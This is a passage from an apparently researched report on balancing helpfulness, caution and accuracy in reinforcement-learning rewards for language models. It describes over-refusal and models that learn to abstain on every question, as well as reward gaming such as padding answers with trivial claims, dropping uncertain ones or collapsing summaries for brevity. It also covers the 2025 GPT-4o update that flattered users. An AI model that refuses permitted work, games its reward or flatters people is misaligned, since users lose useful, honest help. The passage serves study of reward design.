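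Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to groups of samples that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups were the main influence on abstention early in training, and abstaining earns the highest reward in them. Training therefore encourages abstention even on questions the model could have learned to answer. Lowering the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.5 wouldn't weaken the push toward abstention in these groups. The algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards, so the push is equally strong for any abstention reward above the error penalty.

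Their remedy, KARL, makes the reward depend on how the model is currently doing on each question:

- If at least one sample is correct, correct answers earn 1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1.
- If no sample is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1.

Training also has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, a group of responses containing only errors and abstentions has no effect on training, so the model can improve its answers before it learns to abstain more. In the second stage, every question uses the adaptive reward.

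The simpler reward is useful only in moderation. When Llama's first stage used it for every question, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't restore the behaviour because there were no abstentions left to reward. When the first stage didn't use it at all, the final model answered 36.0% of questions correctly, compared with 42.7% for the half-and-half mix.

The table compares the methods on NaturalQuestions. "Reliability" is the measure that Gao and colleagues use to rank them.

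| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 | 44.3 |
| Llama, fixed three-valued | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | −21.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen, fixed three-valued | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 6.8 | 26.0 |
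| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 2.1 | 51.3 |

KARL has the highest reliability for both models. The formula for reliability is

(share answered × share not wrong) + (share abstained × share correct)

A model that abstains on everything and one that gets everything wrong both score 0 on this measure, which is a reason to be wary of it if a false answer is worse than none. When wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones, KARL scores only slightly higher than the fixed reward for Llama, and lower for Qwen. The fixed reward would also score higher for Llama if each error subtracted more than 1.5 times what a correct answer adds.

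KARL looks better on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions from outside the training data. Llama answered 57.7% of the questions correctly with KARL and 39.0% with the fixed reward, but it also made more errors with KARL, 9.5% compared with 4.0%. KARL is the better choice there unless avoiding one error is worth more than about 3.4 correct answers.

The adaptive reward makes a model more likely to answer because it penalizes abstaining as much as an error if even one sampled answer is correct. Suppose training samples eight answers to a question that the model gets right 10% of the time. At least one of the eight will be correct in 57% of cases, so the reward will usually discourage abstaining, even though each answer has a 90% chance of being wrong. That suits an application where missing a correct answer is a serious problem, but it would be a poor rule for questions about drug doses.

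Training with the fixed reward doesn't always reduce accuracy. On NaturalQuestions without retrieved documents, Wei's Llama abstained about 25% of the time after this training, and its accuracy hardly changed, from 43.9% to 43.8%. When Gao and colleagues used the same reward, Llama abstained more than twice as often and its accuracy fell by nearly four points. Wei's model was trained on CRAG and Gao's on NaturalQuestions, and other settings may also have differed, so it isn't clear why Gao's model abstained more.

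### Adjusting the reward for "I don't know"

In principle, a developer can make a model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) with two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer earned −1.

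| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
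| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

Both models abstained more as the reward rose. A reward of −0.5 sets the threshold at 25%, which is the accuracy of a random guess among four options, so abstaining can't beat guessing. Neither model abstained at that setting.

Granite abstained on every question when abstaining earned 0.3, which resembles the abstention trap but may be a sensible response to the reward. With its accuracy from before training, answering every question would earn slightly less than 0 on average, so a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should always abstain. Granite showed some signs of being able to tell them apart, since about 15 of its 21 answers were correct when abstaining earned 0, but 21 answers are too few to be sure.

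Jha and colleagues conclude that rewards for abstaining between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but the results for Granite don't support this. Granite barely changed at −0.25, and at 0 it lost two-thirds of its correct answers. Qwen was steadier, but at 0 it made as many errors as before training and gave about ten fewer correct answers per hundred questions. At 0.3 it avoided 17 errors and lost 17 correct answers. Abstaining at random would have been worse, avoiding only 10 errors and losing about 24 correct answers. Still, Qwen's trade is worthwhile only if avoiding an error matters more than giving a correct answer. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

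The researchers also trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems, where they encountered the other problem Goldberg raised. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce. With an abstention reward of −0.25, accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but the model never abstained.

To introduce abstention, Jha and colleagues first trained Granite on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model was right on 35% of problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. Jha and colleagues compare this with the untrained model, which made twice as many errors and was about ten points more accurate. Compared with the model that had only reinforcement learning, the error rate was eight points lower, but accuracy was 31 points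 lower. The examples taught Granite to abstain but greatly reduced its correct answers, perhaps because they were unrelated to what it knew.

Replacing the answers Granite had got wrong, instead of random ones, worked even less well, though it should have solved this problem. After reinforcement learning with the same reward, that version was right on only 21% of problems. The researchers suspect that its training included too many abstentions, which made up about 60% of its answers after the supervised stage.

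Across the three studies, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 led to abstention rates from about 3% to 100%, depending on the model, the questions and the details of training. A developer can use the threshold to work out which policy would earn the most reward, but has to measure how often a particular model abstains after training.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could instead state how likely its answer is to be correct and leave the threshold to the reader. Damani, Puri and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give a confidence figure with each answer, using the reward

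reward = c − (q − c)²

where q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure long used for weather forecasts.

Suppose that an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 100% confidence earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. Stating 50% earns an average of 0.45, and stating 70% earns 0.49, the highest possible. In general, the average reward is

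p − p × (1 − q)² − (1 − p) × q²

The reward's slope as q changes is 2 × (p − q), so the reward rises until q reaches p and then falls. The best policy is therefore to state the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and Leng's PPO-C formula is not one.

This is like offering the model a range of hedges, each with its own pair of rewards. Stating 50% confidence earns 0.75 if the answer is right and −0.25 if it is wrong, while stating 80% earns 0.96 or −0.64. Each stated confidence is the best choice at exactly one level of certainty.

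The reward is also higher when the model's stated confidence distinguishes questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest. If it always states 60%, its confidence matches its overall accuracy and its average reward is 0.36. If it states 90% on the first half and 30% on the rest, its average reward is 0.45.

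When confidence is accurate, the average reward simplifies to p², which increases with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Some proper scoring rules don't keep this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. Damani and colleagues use the squared penalty for this reason.

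The squared penalty is a well-designed measure of honesty, but it causes the same problem if its weight is too high relative to the reward for being correct. With a weight of 2, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right earns −0.125 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer again does better. The average reward rises with p throughout the range only if the weight is 1 or less.

These derivations show which policy earns the most reward, but not whether training will find it. If training succeeds, one model can serve readers with different confidence thresholds. A quiz app could show every answer with at least 50% confidence, and a pharmacy could hide anything below 95%.

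### Questions without an answer key

All of these rewards require a grader that can tell whether an answer is correct. A grader can do this for trivia, exam questions and many mathematics problems, but not for most requests for advice. If someone asks whether to accept a job in another city, there may never be a correct answer to compare with the model's, even years later.

Long answers are difficult to score even when they deal with facts. According to The Decoder, Schulman pointed out that they are rarely completely wrong. An answer might contain one mistake in a hundred lines of code, or be misleading without being false. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with only three outcomes is poorly suited to long answers.

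Suppose that an answer about moving abroad makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is only 35%. If one false claim makes the whole answer wrong, a model that answers only when it is at least 50% confident will abstain, although nine of the ten claims are probably true. Scoring each claim separately avoids this, but it lets the model raise its reward without improving the answer. If every true claim earns a point, the model can add obvious ones, such as "you will need a passport". If the reward is the average across claims, the model can leave out the claim it is least sure of, which may be the one the person most needs. To prevent this, the grader has to judge how much each claim matters, which again means weighing helpfulness against caution.

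Goldberg suggested having one model compare another's answer with an answer written by a person. This extends the method to questions where a correct answer can be worded differently from the reference answer. It doesn't help when two good answers give different advice, and the comparison can miss errors.

When a grader misses errors, it lowers the threshold at which answering scores better than abstaining. Suppose an error loses 1 point, but the grader marks a fifth of wrong answers as correct. Answering then scores better on average whenever the true chance of being right is above 37.5%, instead of 50%. If the grader misses half of the errors, even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores as much on average as abstaining.

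The annotators in Hosking's study seem to have caught only about one in eleven of the factual errors in authoritative answers. An error penalty of 9 points should make a model answer only when it is more than 90% confident. But with graders like these, the model would gain on average by guessing, however unsure it was. For every eleven wrong answers, it would gain ten points for the errors the graders missed and lose nine for the one they caught. A developer who wants the model to be more cautious about errors may therefore gain more from better fact-checking than from a larger penalty.

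The remaining option is to train on questions that have answers and hope that the caution carries over to other requests. Some evidence suggests that it carries over between subjects. After Wei trained Llama on CRAG, its error rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and its accuracy rose slightly. But in Gao's tests, the fixed three-valued reward cut Llama's accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks by 10.9 points, largely because the model abstained on 28% of them. KARL reduced that loss to 1.8 points. All of these tests have answer keys, so they can't show whether a model trained this way would express the right amount of doubt about a job offer.

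## How does a chosen balance go wrong in training, and how is that noticed?

A developer can choose sensible graders and weights and still end up with a model that is careless, overcautious or too eager to please. The stated weights determine only how the scores are combined. What the model learns also depends on how much each score varies, how easy it is to raise, and whether raising it lowers another.

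### Weight times spread

An objective affects training only through its differences from the group's average, so the typical size of its effect is

stated weight × spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of its scores within the group. Suppose helpfulness and safety have equal weights, but the helpfulness scores have a spread of 0.4 and the safety scores a spread of 0.05. Helpfulness then counts about eight times as much, and safety would need eight times the weight to catch up. This assumes that the two scores are uncorrelated. If the safer answers also tend to be less helpful, training can make the model less safe even though safety has a positive weight.

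The spread of scores varies from request to request, and some of that variation is useful. Safety scores should be nearly equal when every answer is harmless and far apart when one explains how to make a poison. But the spread also depends on how the grader uses its scale. If it gives harmless answers 0.95 and dangerous ones 0.85, safety will have little influence even on the requests where it matters most.

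Training changes the spread of the scores. A pass-or-fail safety score has a spread of 0.5 when half of the answers pass and 0.1 when 99% do, so a fixed weight on it loses about four-fifths of its influence as the model gets safer. By then fewer answers need correcting, but the safety score also does less to stop another objective from undoing the progress.

Some versions of the algorithm also divide by the spread of the combined score. In the example, that spread is about 0.4, so safety contributes about 0.12 after the division. If all the answers to another request were equally helpful, the same small differences in safety would contribute 1. The effect of a stated weight can therefore range from almost none to decisive, depending on the request.

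### Normalising each score separately

The version that divides by the group's spread is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, points out that GRPO discards information when there are several rewards. Suppose a model gives two answers, and two graders each award 0 or 1 to each answer. If the answers have totals of 2 and 0, GRPO converts these to +0.71 and −0.71. It converts totals of 1 and 0 to the same values, so an answer that meets both aims earns no more credit than an answer that meets one.

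The paper's method, GDPO, subtracts the average and divides by the spread for each reward separately before adding the results. Totals of 2 and 0 become +1.41 and −1.41, while totals of 1 and 0 still become +0.71 and −0.71. A final step rescales the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

When two answers meet only the first aim and a third meets only the second, their totals tie. With equal weights, each answer's normalised scores under GDPO cancel exactly, so training favours none of the three, although the paper suggests that GDPO preserves differences in such ties.

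Separate normalisation gives every reward the same spread, which removes the eight-to-one advantage in the example above, but it also enlarges meaningless differences. If a safety grader gives four harmless answers 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, GDPO stretches these differences until they count as much as the differences in helpfulness. Training could then push the model to follow noise in the grader's scores. Pass-or-fail checks, which made up most of the rewards in the paper's experiments, carry less of this risk.

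In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% rather than 76.3%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 points and formatting by 0.6 points.

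The paper also reports a test of GRPO without dividing by the spread of the rewards, a change other developers have adopted for different reasons. Accuracy was 29.3%, but no answer had the right format. The paper attributes this to unstable training. The scales of the two rewards may also have contributed, since correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. When the answers being compared are equally correct, dividing by the spread enlarges a difference in format reward that would otherwise stay small.

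The next experiment rewarded both correct answers to mathematics problems and answers of at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The table shows percentage results on AIME, a hard competition exam.

| Model | Correct: before | Correct: GRPO | Correct: GDPO | Too long: before | Too long: GRPO | Too long: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
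| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for all three models, although none of the models kept its original accuracy. On easier tests, the differences in accuracy were smaller and sometimes favoured GRPO. In a coding experiment with three rewards, models trained with either method solved about the same number of problems, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers. None of these experiments involved hedging or caution about harm, so they support GDPO only for rewards that a program can check.

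### When changing the weight changes almost nothing

Objectives whose scores have equal spreads can still differ in how easy they are to learn. Writing less is easier than solving harder problems, and in the mathematics experiment the smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while its correctness fell.

Liu and colleagues then tried to favour correctness in the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, with either algorithm. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. A developer who tried only the first two reductions might mistake the weight's weak effect for a robust balance.

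Giving the point for length only if the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the number of long answers, so the weight became a usable control.

Refusing is a similarly easy way to score well, and Anthropic gave this as the reason its early models were too cautious. A developer could apply the same remedy by rewarding a polite refusal only when the request calls for one.

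### Objectives that get worse while the reward rises

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study cases in which training improves some objectives and damages others. They count an objective as damaged if it falls from its peak by more than both random variation and 15% of its range, while another improves.

Their explanation starts with a single small training step:

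change in an objective ≈ step size × covariance(its score, combined reward)

The covariance is positive if answers that score well on the objective also tend to have a high combined reward. If it is negative, raising the reward lowers the objective.

For example, the four answers to the paracetamol question had marks of 9, 7, 4 and 0 for helpfulness and 6, 6, 9 and 10 for safety. The table assumes that the model gives each answer equally often.

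| Weight of safety (helpfulness = 1) | Covariance for helpfulness | Covariance for safety | Effect of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75 | −2.56 | Safety falls |
| 1.9 | 0.58 | 0.31 | Both rise |
| 3 | −5.75 | 3.81 | Helpfulness falls |

Both objectives improve only if safety has between about 1.8 and 2 times the weight of helpfulness. Equal weights would lower the model's safety scores from this grader. The range shifts as training changes how often the model gives each answer.

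Training can greatly amplify the effect of a small error in the weights. Lu and Jiang consider a case with two possible answers, where each step multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by the same factor. Suppose the unsafe answer scores 0.1 points higher, starts with a probability of 10%, and the step size is 1. Its probability is 94% after 50 steps and over 99.9% after 100. The penalty for moving away from the starting model can prevent this. If the penalty's coefficient, β, is 0.1, the best policy gives the unsafe answer a probability of only 23%, however long training lasts.

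In practice, Lu and Jiang found interference under most of the methods they tried. They tested nine existing ways of combining objectives, including the plain weighted sum and the Lagrange multiplier, and one of their own. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they rewarded accuracy, clarity and brevity. Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that suffered. With a plain sum, one small Qwen2.5 model finished at 36% accuracy, compared with 54% when they rewarded accuracy alone, so instability in training can't explain most of the loss.

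In other tests, the share of working programs fell from 57% to 42% as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four and lost most of their content. Part of the cause was that the brevity reward went to answers shorter than the average of all earlier ones. As answers got shorter, that average fell, so the model could always earn more reward by writing even less.

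On IFEval, a test of following instructions, helpfulness was scored only by word count, and the score reached its maximum at 150 words. That score ended 0.04 below its starting value while instruction-following rose by 0.19, and the helpfulness score's covariance with the reward was negative for about 42% of prompts. The score conflicted with the brevity reward by design, so the test shows that two opposing rewards interfere, but not that real helpfulness suffers in the same way.

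The study provides even less evidence about harm. It included a safety dataset, but it measured harmlessness with a classifier for toxic language, which would probably pass politely worded instructions for making a weapon. The model already scored 0.999 on this measure before training.

The covariance explanation is also incomplete. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from its peak even though its covariance was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that their rule describes only one training step. They suggest that training can also stall at answers that satisfy the easy objectives if the model rarely produces the best answer to begin with. Of the 19 affected runs, 18 involved two Qwen2.5 models, while almost every method improved all three objectives in Qwen3-1.7B, so weights that suit one model can fail on another. Stalling might explain this difference.

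Their remedy, COVER, tracks each objective's covariance during training. When a running average falls below a target, it raises that objective's weight:

ln(new weight) = ln(weight) + rate × (target − average covariance)

The method never lowers a weight, but raising one reduces the others' share. On MATH-500, the best setting raised the Qwen2.5 model's final accuracy from 36% to 44%, averaged over three runs, while its brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

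At that setting the covariance never reached its target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until that weight made up 74% of the total. A schedule that increased the weight over time might have done as well. With a target inside the covariance's normal range, COVER did no better than the plain sum. It also failed to prevent the collapse of the news summaries, and in a 7-billion-parameter model only one of the targets helped reliably. COVER seems useful when an objective declines slowly enough for COVER to raise its weight in time.

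### Rebalancing the updates

Other methods keep the scores the same and change how they affect the model's parameters. Each objective has a gradient, the direction of change that improves it fastest, and a longer gradient means faster improvement. An older algorithm, multiple-gradient descent, looks for a combined direction that improves every objective by the same amount. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that this limits progress on an objective that could still improve a lot when another is already close to its best.

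The GAPO method divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p, then combines the results. Suppose the gradients for helpfulness and safety are at right angles, and the helpfulness gradient is four times as long. The older algorithm improves both scores equally. GAPO improves helpfulness four times as fast as safety when p is 1, and sixteen times as fast when p is 2. Adding the original gradients with equal weights would also improve helpfulness sixteen times as fast.

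GAPO differs more from an ordinary sum when the gradients conflict. A sum can then worsen the objective with the shorter gradient, whereas GAPO moves in a direction that improves both, if one exists. With p at 1, multiplying all the safety scores by ten doesn't change that direction, so their scale no longer affects how much weight safety gets.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and used the same two models to score the results. Higher scores are better in every column.

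| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Answers rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts, so its helpfulness fell sharply. GAPO beat Safe RLHF on both scores, and GPT-4o, used as an outside judge, also preferred the version with p = 1. But the scores in the table come from the same rewards used in training, so they may exaggerate the gains.

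Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met the limit on average harm, so the weight on harm fell quickly and training concentrated on helpfulness. If they are right, the algorithm worked as intended but the limit was too loose.

A second version, P-GAPO, scales the gradients to equal length and then multiplies them by weights that a user supplies. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 on helpfulness, it gave better combinations of the two scores than a weighted sum in most cases, but the weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8.

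### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product involved a new reward. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly for people with mental health difficulties or a strong emotional reliance on the model.

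OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

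A new signal can have this effect even if the main reward doesn't change. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than a candid one on the main reward, but 1 point higher on predicted user ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.4, the candid answer leads by 0.1. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and training starts to favour it.

These numbers are invented, because OpenAI published no weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the changes may have played a part. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' written rules, attributes the sycophancy to suboptimal weighting of feedback signals. That is a fair reading, but it sounds more certain than OpenAI's account. Without training runs that leave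 out one change at a time, outsiders can't tell how much the new signal contributed.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the sycophancy for several reasons. None of them tested for it, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's written rules discourage the behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. Results from the general tests and from a trial with a small number of real users looked good.

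That trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people rate flattering answers higher, a reward based on those ratings will encourage flattery, and the flattery will look like an improvement in a trial that uses them.

Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

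The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

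### Measures that need a partner

Sycophancy went unnoticed partly because no metric would have worsened as the model became more agreeable. Most measures of balance can miss failures in a similar way, because a useless model can get a perfect score on them.

| Measure | How a useless model scores well | What to measure with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | Refuses everything | Refusals of similar harmless requests |
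| Factual errors | Abstains on everything | Abstentions and correct answers |
| Sycophancy | Disagrees with everyone | Needless criticism |
| Points on a rubric | Writes at great length | Length of the answer |

The failures in the first two rows have already happened, in OpenAI's accidental over-refusal and in the models that learned to abstain on every question. If both measures in a pair improve, the model has probably got better at telling the cases apart. If one improves and the other gets worse, training may only have shifted the balance, and the developer has to decide whether the gain justifies the loss.

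Recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's safety, report some of these pairs. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's cards, notes that the model responded safely to 99.78% of harmful requests. That rate had almost no room left to improve, so the refusal rate for harmless requests was more informative. Opus 4.5 refused only about one in 430 of them (0.23%), but that is more than four times Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0.05%.

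Later cards describe both gains and trade-offs. Anthropic said in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 responded safely to most harmful requests while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The June card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, in tests of cyber-related requests in Anthropic's coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The card also reports much less sycophancy, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests the opposite fault.

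Some refusals come from separate classifiers rather than the trained model. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says these classifiers will continue to block some harmless cybersecurity requests as a precaution. They do this less often than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but more often than Opus 5's. A developer who wants to correct a reward has to count these blocks separately, because retraining the model won't remove them.

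The GPT-6 Astra card plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra improves on both, and OpenAI says it is also less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats. This matters because a model can comply with a harmless request but still bury the answer in warnings, and counting refusals would not detect this.

The card also corrects some medical test scores for answer length. On a test of questions from clinicians, Astra loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which reduces its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5, whose answers were longer, loses more than five points.

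The card covers caution about error less completely. It reports how Astra performed on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model, measuring how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, but a model could improve on both by answering less, and the card gives no abstention rate. The test also favors new models, because OpenAI collected questions that older models got wrong, and a new model won't necessarily make the same mistakes.

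### Checks on the reward, and on the run

A developer can detect some faults before training begins by having the starting model generate several answers to each of a few hundred requests and scoring every answer on each objective. The developer then calculates the spread of each score, the correlations between scores, and the covariance of each score with the combined reward. The spreads show the effective weights, and a negative covariance indicates that the first training steps will make that objective worse. These checks take very little compute compared with a training run, but the developer has to repeat them as the model changes.

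Random samples may contain few examples of the fault that matters most, so the developer also needs pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, such as a helpful answer to a harmless request and a refusal of the same request. For sycophancy, each pair could contain a candid answer and a flattering one to the same request. If adding a new signal makes the flattering answer outscore the candid one in more pairs, the developer should lower the signal's weight or drop it.

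During training, the combined reward can rise while one objective collapses. A separate graph for each objective would show this. In Lu and Jiang's tests on MATH-500, accuracy with several rewards peaked within the first 40 steps or so and then declined. A developer who had saved earlier copies of the model could go back to one, though it would be less concise and less clear than the final version.

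The most direct way to see what a weight does is to repeat the training with several values of it. If the results hardly change, as when Liu and colleagues halved the weight on length, something other than the weight is controlling the balance. If the results change abruptly between two neighbouring values, a small difference in the data or the grader could also change them abruptly. A gradual change suggests that the developer can use the weight to adjust the balance.

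Each of these runs costs as much as the original, so developers have good reason to do them on a small model first. But in Lu and Jiang's experiments, accuracy fell in one small model and rose in another with the same rewards and weights, so developers would still have to test the chosen weights on the model they plan to release.
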